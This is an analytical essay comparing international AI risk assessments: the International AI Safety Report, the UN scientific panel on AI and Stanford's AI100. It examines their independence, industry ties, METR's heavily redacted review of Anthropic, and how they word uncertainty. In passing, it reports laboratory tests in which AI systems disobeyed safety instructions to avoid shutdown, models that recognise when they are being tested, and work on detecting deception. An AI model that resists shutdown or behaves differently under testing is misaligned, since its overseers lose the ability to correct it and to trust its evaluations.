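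The complaint about dictating policy is weak, since the panel's rules forbid it even to recommend one. The worry about authoritarian influence is stronger. Any government can nominate candidates, and Ukraine abstained because it believed that the Russian member had close links to Russian state institutions. But Russia and China have no vote on the panel's text. They would have far more influence under line-by-line approval, where each could block a sentence.

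On transparency, Secretary-General Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. His statement does not explain why these 40 people were chosen over the others.

The United States had not forced a vote on the panel's creation in August 2025, though it was willing to vote alone. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against an unrelated text on cooperation with former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

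In February, 117 governments voted to approve the panel's 40 members. This was not an endorsement of the panel's findings, because the panel published nothing until more than four months later. A country that voted yes could still reject the report in July.

Governments' statements at the June briefing to the Assembly suggest what they would have asked for if they had controlled the text. India wanted the panel to give AI's benefits as much attention as its risks and to avoid policy prescription. China hoped for practical recommendations, especially on helping developing countries. Russia wanted a politically neutral report that kept strictly to non-military AI, while France urged the members not to be afraid to sound the alarm. The United States did not speak. Bengio could tell the Assembly that the panel would make no recommendations, and could publish on that basis without anyone's permission.

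### Have governments used the reports?

Approval and endorsement matter mainly if they affect what governments do. Both AI assessments have had some influence without line-by-line approval. Tanner and colleagues write that the panel's report informed the UN's first Global Dialogue, to which all 193 member states were invited. Maria Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report for its account of AI's impacts and risks. France's representative expected the panel's work to help prepare the Geneva summit in 2027.

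These are uses in diplomacy and in another assessment. They don't show that a government wrote a law differently because of a finding. That is much harder to establish, because officials may act on a report without citing it, or cite it to justify a decision they had already made.

Comparing countries that backed the International AI Safety Report with countries that didn't would help only somewhat, because governments that already worry about AI are more likely both to support an assessment and to pass AI laws. They might have passed the same laws without the report. The United States could provide a cleaner test, since its federal government refused to back the 2026 edition. If American agencies or state legislatures rely on that edition anyway, then a government's endorsement matters less than whether its officials find the report useful.

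## Independence from companies, funders and host governments

Officials are more likely to use an assessment if they believe nobody with a stake in AI shaped its findings. The people behind both assessments promise such independence. The UN describes its panel's members as "independent of any government, company or institution", and Secretary-General Guterres called it "fully independent" in CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. The UK government wrote of the 2025 International AI Safety Report that "there was no industry or government influence over the content".

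Taken literally, these claims go too far. Some members of the UN panel work for Google, Microsoft and Meta. In its statement, the UK government also mentions feedback from industry leaders, which the chair and writers included "where needed". A comment that changes a sentence has influenced the content. A more accurate claim would have been that no company or government could force a change. How much that protects a report depends on its safeguards against influence from its host governments, its donors, the companies it assesses and its own members' convictions.

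### Host governments

The British state legally owns the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, is marked "Crown owned" and has a report number from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It lists 14 people in its secretariat, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, which Bengio founded.

The secretariat helps to choose the writers and passes on the advisory panel's comments, so a biased secretariat could distort the report to some extent without writing any of it. The UK government also works with companies the report assesses. The AI Security Institute, for example, works with Anthropic on the safety of Anthropic's models, and might be reluctant to publish harsh criticism of a partner.

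The main safeguard is that Bengio, not the secretariat, has the final say. Sharing the work with Mila makes the report less dependent on one government, though more dependent on Bengio. The report's licence lets anyone copy and republish it, so the UK could not easily suppress an edition it disliked, but it could stop supporting the next one.

No single government hosts the UN panel, but the UN has policies and ambitions of its own. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that member states did not want to leave the panel's support to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone, and wanted to use the expertise of other UN agencies. As a result, the support came from several UN bodies, which the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists. Nine people from that office coordinated the work, raised money and handled communications.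 Nine rapporteurs came from five other UN bodies, including UNESCO, which has its own recommendation on the ethics of AI. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting.

Those three drafters answer to the panel on content and wording, and to their university only on administrative matters. The rule is useful because 40 busy scientists with about three months to produce a report probably left much of the phrasing to staff. But the footnote describing the rule covers only the drafters, not the rapporteurs. Tucker and colleagues want a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and the UN office, which has its own policy mandate.

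The members have also promised not to seek or accept instructions about their work "from any Government or other source". A member can cite that promise to refuse a minister's request, but it is less useful against unspoken pressure. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, so both presumably know which conclusions their governments would prefer without being told.

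### Funders

The UN panel's donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife. The secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

Tucker and colleagues object that naming donors doesn't in itself manage their influence. The preliminary report doesn't give the amounts, separate money from help in kind, or state any conditions. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. But the amounts matter, because a government that supplied 80 per cent of the budget could close the panel by withdrawing, whereas a donor of 10 per cent could cause only a brief disruption. Tucker and colleagues recommend a pooled fund, so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

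They also find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth are paying for a report that warns about concentrated power in AI. The warning itself is some reassurance, since it doesn't help donors who wanted to protect technology companies. But the donors may have liked this finding for other reasons. Germany, Japan and Spain each have less computing power for AI than either the United States or China, so they have their own reasons to want the world to worry about dependence on American and Chinese AI. The finding could still be right, and anyone can check it against the data on computing clusters.

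The critics have funders too. Their laboratory at Umeå University receives grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation, and Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. The article discloses all this in a short statement at the end.

The International AI Safety Report has fewer backers. Its most important supporter is its host, the UK government, which commissioned it and supplies most of the secretariat.

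### Company staff as reviewers and members

The two assessments treat company employees differently. Bengio lets companies comment on drafts, but none of the 2026 edition's writers lists a developer of commercial AI models as an employer. At least eight of the UN panel's 40 members hold a position in a company, according to the UN's *Panel Members*.

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
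| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Maximilian Nickel | Research director at Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Chief scientist at Salesforce and professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Managing director for human-centric AI at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank |
| Román Orús | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing |
| Tuka Alhanai | Founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm |
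| Awa Bousso Dramé | Chief executive of CoastGIS |

Three more members founded or co-founded technology businesses, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Such people are worth including because they know how companies build and sell AI, and some of them, such as Tadesse, work on problems that most academics in rich countries never see. They are also unlikely to act as a bloc, because a research director at Meta and the head of a small coastal-mapping firm want different things. The UN's limit of two members per affiliation stops any one company from filling the panel. Still, because the members try to agree on a text, a few determined people can soften a sentence without majority support.

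People can also have interests that their employer's name doesn't reveal. Professors can hold shares, consult for companies or run laboratories on company grants. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, raises this concern about the panel that advises the European Union on its AI Act. It cites research comparing technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's.

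Candidates for the UN panel had to disclose their interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the public has not seen individual declarations. Other bodies handle this in several ways:

- The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.
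- The European Commission publishes declarations of interest, along with biographies, for the experts on its own AI panel.

The last example suggests that AI experts will serve even if they have to declare their interests in public. The UN panel could adopt the same practice without new permission from governments, since the resolution leaves the panel's rules of procedure open. Oweke notes that at the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the policy on conflicts of interest. If the UN panel writes its own policy, its members will be regulating themselves.

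Declarations of interest also need to have consequences. Tucker and colleagues propose a committee that could ask members to stay out of particular discussions. The panel's references include a Meta paper on its Llama models and a Sberbank announcement of its GigaChat models. Citing them is normal, but a rule that kept Nickel and Neznamov away from passages about their employers' products would barely hinder the panel, and readers wouldn't have to wonder whether those ties had influenced the text.

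### Evidence from companies

An assessor with no ties to industry would still have to rely on industry's evidence. The UN panel warns that developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel itself bases claims about AI's abilities on similar evidence, including developers' benchmark scores, without saying how it corrects for the source.

Assessments often have to rely on company evidence because no other source exists. Only the developer can test a model before anyone else has it, so a report that ignored company documents would give governments little information about the newest systems. Company statements are more believable when they are bad for business, as when several developers admitted in 2025 that they could not rule out their models helping a novice to make a biological weapon. A company's statement that its model is safe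 needs more checking.

Bengio and colleagues mark a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half its authors are affiliated with such a company. In the 2026 edition of their report, 42 of the first 93 references (45 per cent) have an asterisk. Those 93 mostly concern what general-purpose AI is and how developers build it.

The share of references with an asterisk varies a lot within that list. Of the first 39 references, 31 have one, compared with 11 of the next 54. The high share in the first group is mostly reasonable, because many of those references describe particular models and agents, and Google is the obvious source for a description of its own model. A high share would be more troubling in a chapter on whether safeguards work.

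The marking also misses some papers. Google researchers wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, but its reference has no asterisk. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions and a Google paper from the same year on step-by-step reasoning are also unmarked. Marking these three would raise the share to 48 per cent. All three appeared in conference proceedings, whereas every marked reference among the 93 is a company document or a paper posted online without a journal or conference. The team may therefore have overlooked the authors' employers when a paper had an academic publisher.

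The asterisk is imperfect, but the UN panel's list of sources has no equivalent. It includes Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign that used AI, for instance, with no mark to separate it from academic work.

### The members' own convictions

Bengio chairs one assessment, co-chairs the other and is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he launched to develop safer kinds of AI. If governments concluded that today's AI was dangerous, LawZero's work would look more important and donors might give it more money, though Bengio would not get rich. He has also staked his reputation on warning about AI, which gives him a reason to want the warning taken seriously.

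Yoshua Bengio tries to keep his roles separate. When he argued in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, he made clear that he was speaking as a researcher, not as the report's chair. This is good practice, but he brings the same beliefs to the report whenever he has to settle its wording.

Several other people have worked on both projects. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the UN panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, was on that report's Expert Advisory Panel, and Hoda Heidari helped write the 2025 edition. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, represents the UN on the Expert Advisory Panel. In all, at least five of the UN panel's 40 members have had a named role in the International AI Safety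 Reports.

Overlap saves time, since people who have already read the research can summarise it faster. But it also lets a mistake or a slanted description pass from one report to the next, because fewer outsiders are there to notice it. Tucker and colleagues suspect that something like this affected the UN panel's priorities. They think the preliminary report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophe at the expense of existing harms, and note that this matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They criticise the panel for never explaining how it chose its topics, though they don't doubt those members' integrity. Without that explanation, readers can't tell whether the emphasis was a considered judgement or a result of who happened to be on the panel.

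People who strongly disagree with Bengio about the danger have also worked on his report, including Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan on the 2026 edition. The report's disclaimer says that it may not represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair. But these contributors could object to exaggerations in the draft, and the published text states that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. None of the three is on the UN panel, though its report cites at least three papers that Kapoor co-wrote.

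Excluding everyone with a strong opinion would not work, because most people who have studied AI risk for years have one. A balance of opinions is more realistic, if the people choosing the members want it.

### What METR could not publish

All of these safeguards apply to the people who write assessments. The safeguards can't give them access to evidence that companies keep private, which now includes some of the most important evidence about AI risk.

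Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit evaluator, unusual access to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project for eleven weeks from August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

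For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The assessment reports that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could speed up other AI developers.

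The remaining evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. An outsider could therefore conclude that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had almost tripled. METR settled on about 2, partly because of information that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

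METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It therefore might not convince everyone, but the ambiguity is also a reason to let more people interpret it.

Anthropic has not always redacted so much. It could veto the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, however, and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and no redactions mattered to its conclusions except where noted. Redactions were heaviest when METR had the deepest access, so governments may have to choose between evaluators with more access and those with more freedom to publish.

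Deep access can still reveal things the public would otherwise miss. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up the company's research but had not doubled its pace. METR read a private version, which, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate of a speed-up of just below 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement may have been true, but a minister who read it would have felt safer than one who read the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's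 early-warning threshold.

Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, a reference to METR's assessment would not get an asterisk, because METR is a nonprofit. The report's asterisks would therefore not show readers that Anthropic supplied the data and decided how much of it METR could publish.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before the assessment, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more forgiving in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if METR could not have published otherwise, and he thinks the US Congress should demand the full version.

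A committee of the British House of Commons has asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on the company. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) argues that commercial secrecy may justify keeping material from the public but not from a parliamentary committee, and asks for a confidential copy by 11 December.

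Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some merit. If the redacted pages would help rivals build powerful AI sooner, publishing them could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure. A confidential copy would mostly avoid that problem, although every extra reader makes a leak more likely. If Anthropic agrees to Byrne's request, a group of British MPs will have evidence about the speed of AI progress that the scientists writing the two international assessments lack.

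## How the reports handle thin evidence and disagreement

Scientists would still know too little to settle how dangerous AI will become even if Anthropic released every page that METR had to withhold. Assessment writers have to advise governments before the evidence is complete, and they disagree about what the available evidence means. Governments depend on the wording of the assessments to tell a guess from a well-tested finding, and a minority opinion from one that most experts share.

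### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early could entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for more evidence could leave people exposed. The report gives both dangers equal weight.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used the same term five months later but left out the drawbacks of acting too early. It said only that policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, and that the evidence may arrive too late. A minister who read only the UN report would therefore see a stronger case for acting now. The panel is also more hopeful, calling the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It thinks researchers can gather evidence faster by building harder tests, examining the inner workings of models for signs of deception, and monitoring AI systems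 after release.

Successive reports show how long evidence can take to appear. In May 2024, Bengio's interim report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks, and no strong evidence that it helped people make biological weapons. By February 2026, companies' security reports and safety tests had given reason to worry about both. A government that decided in 2024 to wait for evidence would have had some within two years, but by then the companies would have released the models.

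The interim report was accurately worded and warned that researchers had barely assessed future large-scale threats. But a busy reader could easily miss that "no strong evidence" can mean either that researchers looked hard and found nothing or that hardly anyone looked.

### Should governments wait for firm evidence?

Stephen Casper, who wrote the 2026 report's section on technical safeguards, thinks demanding firm evidence before regulating favours inaction. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much easier to measure than others, and harms without precedent leave no data. Defenders of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to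 start with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to register their models, report incidents and undergo independent assessments.

Other researchers worry more about bad rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a small number of systems.

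The European Union's AI Act shows how a rule can become outdated. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. This made sense when most progress came from larger training runs. But Bengio reported in 2024 that techniques applied after the initial training, many of them cheap, could raise a model's score on a test more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ calculations falls below the threshold, but with such techniques it could perform like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, so this mistake is easier to correct than most.

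The two sides agree on more than you would expect from their slogans. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues want policy to rest on evidence, but they also want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect independent researchers. These measures are close to the ones Casper lists. Bommasani and Casper both helped write all three International AI Safety Reports.

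People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on reporting requirements, because these are useful either way. They find it harder to agree on rules that stop companies from building or releasing something. A sensible test for those rules is whether the government could undo the rule more easily than people could undo the harm it is meant to prevent. A six-month delay to one model passes that test more easily than a permanent licensing system that only the largest companies can afford.

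### Loss of control in four reports

| Report | Main claim | Evidence it emphasises | Wording of uncertainty | Who disagrees, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Current AI can't cause it, but efforts to build autonomous AI might | What current systems can't do | "Some experts believe" | Unnamed experts, who differ on plausibility, timing and prevention |
| First full, January 2025 | Current AI can't cause it, and opinion on the next several years varies greatly | Limits of current systems, with a late note on o3's test results | Implausible to some, likely to others | Three unnamed groups |
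| Second full, February 2026 | Current AI can't cause it, but is improving at relevant skills | Longer autonomous work, and models that recognise tests | Hypothetical, with widely varying opinion | Unnamed experts, who expect different abilities, behaviour and uses of AI |
| UN, July 2026 | People lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous AI | Laboratory tests in which AI disobeyed safety instructions to avoid shutdown | "No scientific guarantees" | The summary mentions no disagreement |

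The first full report, chaired by Bengio, describes the range of opinion most clearly. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest probability but think its severity warrants attention. The summary does not indicate how many experts hold each view, although AI Impacts had already asked more than a thousand researchers a closely related question.

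Later evidence mostly supports the view in Bengio's interim report that experts often disagree about large-scale risks because they expect different rates of progress and different responses from society. But differing expectations about the speed of progress explain less of the disagreement than people might assume. Among participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament who answered the follow-up questions, the gap between domain experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

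The diagnosis also leaves out disagreement about what counts as evidence, which divided the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. A sceptic and a concerned participant could agree on how fast AI will improve and how governments will respond, but still interpret the same laboratory test differently.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI smooths over the dispute more than Bengio's teams did. Its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus, but its summary relies on sentences that both sides could accept. An optimist can agree that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions, because engineers can rarely guarantee anything. The panel also writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader could accept that sentence whether they put the chance of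 catastrophe at 0.1 per cent or 50 per cent.

Changing definitions make the reports harder to compare. In 2024, loss of control meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when those systems were clearly causing harm. The UN panel's brief of September 2026 used a broader definition than Bengio's teams did. A more alarming sentence in a later report may therefore reflect a broader definition as well as new evidence.

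### The pace of progress in four reports

| Report | Main claim | Evidence it emphasises | Wording of uncertainty | Who disagrees, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Growth in computing power, data and efficiency | Experts "disagree on what to expect" | Two unnamed groups, with detailed reasons |
| First full, January 2025 | The same range, but progress may stay fast or accelerate | o3's test results | "May remain high or even accelerate" | Many experts, including the chair, had underestimated AI |
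| Second full, February 2026 | Progress could slow, continue or accelerate | Recent trends and investment in data centres | All three paths are "plausible" | The summary gives causes for each path but no groups of experts |
| UN, July 2026 | Progress is rapid and in some areas accelerating | Test scores and the length of software tasks | "If this rate of improvement continues" | The summary mentions no disagreement |

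Bengio's interim report gives the fullest account of a disagreement in any of the four reports. Developers were increasing the computing power used to train the leading models about fourfold each year. Some researchers thought that continuing this growth, with moderate new ideas, could produce AI that matched people at most mental tasks. Others thought that current systems lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as common sense, an understanding of cause and effect, and a flexible model of the world. They thought progress would require breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. The passage cites one work for the optimistic view and five for the sceptical one, so readers can identify some of the sceptics from the references.

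The interim report also covers a narrower dispute about whether AI gains new abilities suddenly. Language models had seemed to become able to add large numbers once they reached a certain size. Some researchers replied that the jump came from the way people scored the answers. Suppose, to simplify, that a model has to get five digits right and has the same chance of getting each one. If that chance rises steadily from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent. Counting only perfect answers therefore shows a leap where counting correct digits would show gradual improvement. The dispute matters for the evidence dilemma because gradual improvement would give governments more warning.

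Reasons like these remain useful after a report goes out of date, because readers can check them against later events. AI systems have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the top score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, has risen from 19 to 88 per cent. A reader of the interim report can see that these results count against sceptics who expected reasoning to stall, but are weaker evidence about common sense or open-ended work.

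By 2026 the disagreement had largely disappeared from the reports' summaries. Bengio and colleagues describe what AI might do rather than what different experts expect. A minister can learn from their three paths to 2030 which signs to watch for, but not whether most experts think one path is much more likely than the others.

Some of the change is reasonable, since the evidence for rapid progress had become much stronger. But a precise trend can still hide a lot of uncertainty. The UN panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the length by about 11 and the faster one by 64. An office that prepared for the slower rate could be badly unprepared for the faster one.

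### The climate panel's scale

The IPCC reduces vagueness in its reports by defining probability terms numerically. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. "Unlikely" means 33 per cent or less, and "exceptionally unlikely" 1 per cent or less. Authors separately rate their confidence in a finding, based on the quality of the evidence and how consistent it is. None of the four AI reports has a scale like this.

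People can agree on a phrase but mean different things by it. Sherman Kent, who directed intelligence estimates at the CIA, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). His office had described an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 as "a serious possibility". Kent meant a chance of about 65 per cent. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

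A scale only partly solves this problem. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by David Budescu and colleagues, tested the IPCC's vocabulary in 24 countries. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. They interpreted the words more accurately when the numbers appeared beside them.

The scale would also work badly for the most disputed AI risks. It would class both groups' final estimates in the adversarial collaboration, 0.12 and 20 per cent, as "unlikely", although one is more than 160 times the other. "Exceptionally unlikely" would fit the sceptics' estimate, but it would also cover a 1 per cent chance, which is high for a catastrophe.

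The IPCC is more cautious about processes it understands poorly. In its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, it gave likely ranges for sea level rise. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high, because scientists don't know enough about how ice sheets collapse. People who assess AI have to deal with poorly understood processes much more often.

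The reports would be more useful if they copied the IPCC's separate ratings for evidence and agreement. For example, a report in early 2026 might have stated that AI systems could not yet escape human control (medium evidence, high agreement), and that much more capable systems might do so (limited evidence, low agreement). A minister could then have seen that experts were still arguing about the second claim.

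### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on numerical estimates of extinction risk. They argue that nobody has records of other civilisations that built superintelligence, so forecasters can't estimate the risk the way an insurer estimates your chance of a car crash from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters also have no theory of AI comparable to the physics that helps astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids. They have to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess made to look precise.

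A forecaster's record doesn't help much, because it rarely shows whether the person can tell a small risk from a tiny one. Suppose you checked someone's forecasts for 100 unrelated disasters, each of which really had a 1 per cent chance of happening. There would be a 37 per cent chance that none of them happened. If none did, a forecaster who had put each risk at 0.1 per cent could easily look excellent.

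Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's intuition is not such a reason.

But a government that refuses to use a number still has to decide what to do, and its decision implies a judgement about the odds. It can make that judgement explicit by working out how much a policy would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A testing requirement that cost $1 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by at least one in 3.4 million. A slowdown that cost $300 billion, about 1 per cent of the country's annual output, would have to lower it by about one in 11,000.

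Suppose either policy would remove a tenth of the risk. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, a tenth of which is about one in 2,600. The domain experts put it at 3 per cent, a tenth of which is about one in 330. Both policies would pass on either estimate, so their disagreement would not affect the decision. The most sceptical participant in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.0001 per cent. A tenth of that is one in 10 million, and both policies would fail.

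This is a good reply to the claim that the numbers are useless, since a rough estimate can be enough to make a decision. But nobody knows whether a slowdown would cut the risk by a tenth, leave it unchanged, or increase it. The stakes are also so large that the calculation would justify almost any policy that someone claims will help slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this is a poor basis for expensive restrictions. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile across the whole range of estimates, which works for incident reporting but does not help a government decide whether to impose a pause.

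Conditional forecasts avoid some of the difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, and the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That ratio is still a judgement, but a government considering whether to slow AI down needs to know how the risk differs between the scenarios more than it needs a single overall estimate.

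The assessments could therefore report the range of experts' estimates without giving a probability of their own. How the answers of 2,778 surveyed researchers varied is a fact about expert opinion, and Bengio or the UN panel could report it without endorsing any of the numbers.

### The AI100 report, written without governments

Assessors might blur disagreements because governments are watching. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a point of comparison because governments don't nominate anyone to it. A standing committee of AI experts commissioned its latest report (Stanford HAI, *AI100*, 2026). The 12 panellists, led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, published it on 10 November 2026 (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026).

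The AI100 panel was freer than the UN panel in its choice of subjects. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists its 12 main findings. One is that military AI has become a transformative force in active conflicts, a subject the UN panel is not allowed to assess. Another is that investment in AI is supporting parts of the American economy and raising fears of a financial bubble. The AI100 panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't yet show up in national economic data or companies' returns.

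The main findings are no more explicit about disagreement. The panel concludes that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. That sentence addresses the concerns of people who fear an AI takeover and people who put present harms first, but it doesn't mention that they disagree about which should have priority. It reads like a diplomatic compromise, although no diplomats were involved. Any group that has to sign a single text may write this way, so removing governments from the process would not be enough to reveal disagreements.

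The panel finds that building AI with ever more data and computing power is reaching its limits, and that developers are turning to models that spend longer reasoning. It also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. These views are compatible, but the panel doesn't say in its main findings how likely the pace is to continue.

Each AI100 panel answers the same 12 standing questions and compares its answers with those of the previous panel, a practice the other assessments could copy. Readers can see what earlier experts missed, and the 2026 panel admits that few people predicted where AI would be today. However, a new report appears only every five years, and the panel warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". If the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will double more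 than eight times before the next report.

### Public opinion in the assessments

The AI100 panel also concludes that AI is reshaping billions of lives while the public has had little say in how companies develop and use it. The public has had little say in the assessments either. Civil-society organisations review the International AI Safety Report, but they are no substitute for a random sample of citizens. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that governments face the complex task of aligning developers' choices with the public interest, but its summary includes no evidence of what the public considers to be in its interest.

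There is good reason to keep opinion polls out of findings on technical questions, such as whether an AI system can evade its operators, because a majority vote can't answer them. But the reports also leave governments with questions that are partly about values. Bengio's interim report, for instance, states that policymakers must judge how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous. Surveys can measure how much risk people will accept, and for what benefit.

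Assessors could report such results without recommending a policy, just as they report how many people use AI. They would need to explain that answers depend on how the questions are worded and differ between countries. Ipsos has already asked people in 30 countries whether they trust their government to regulate AI. The Indonesian government might learn from the results that its citizens do, and the US government that its citizens mostly don't.
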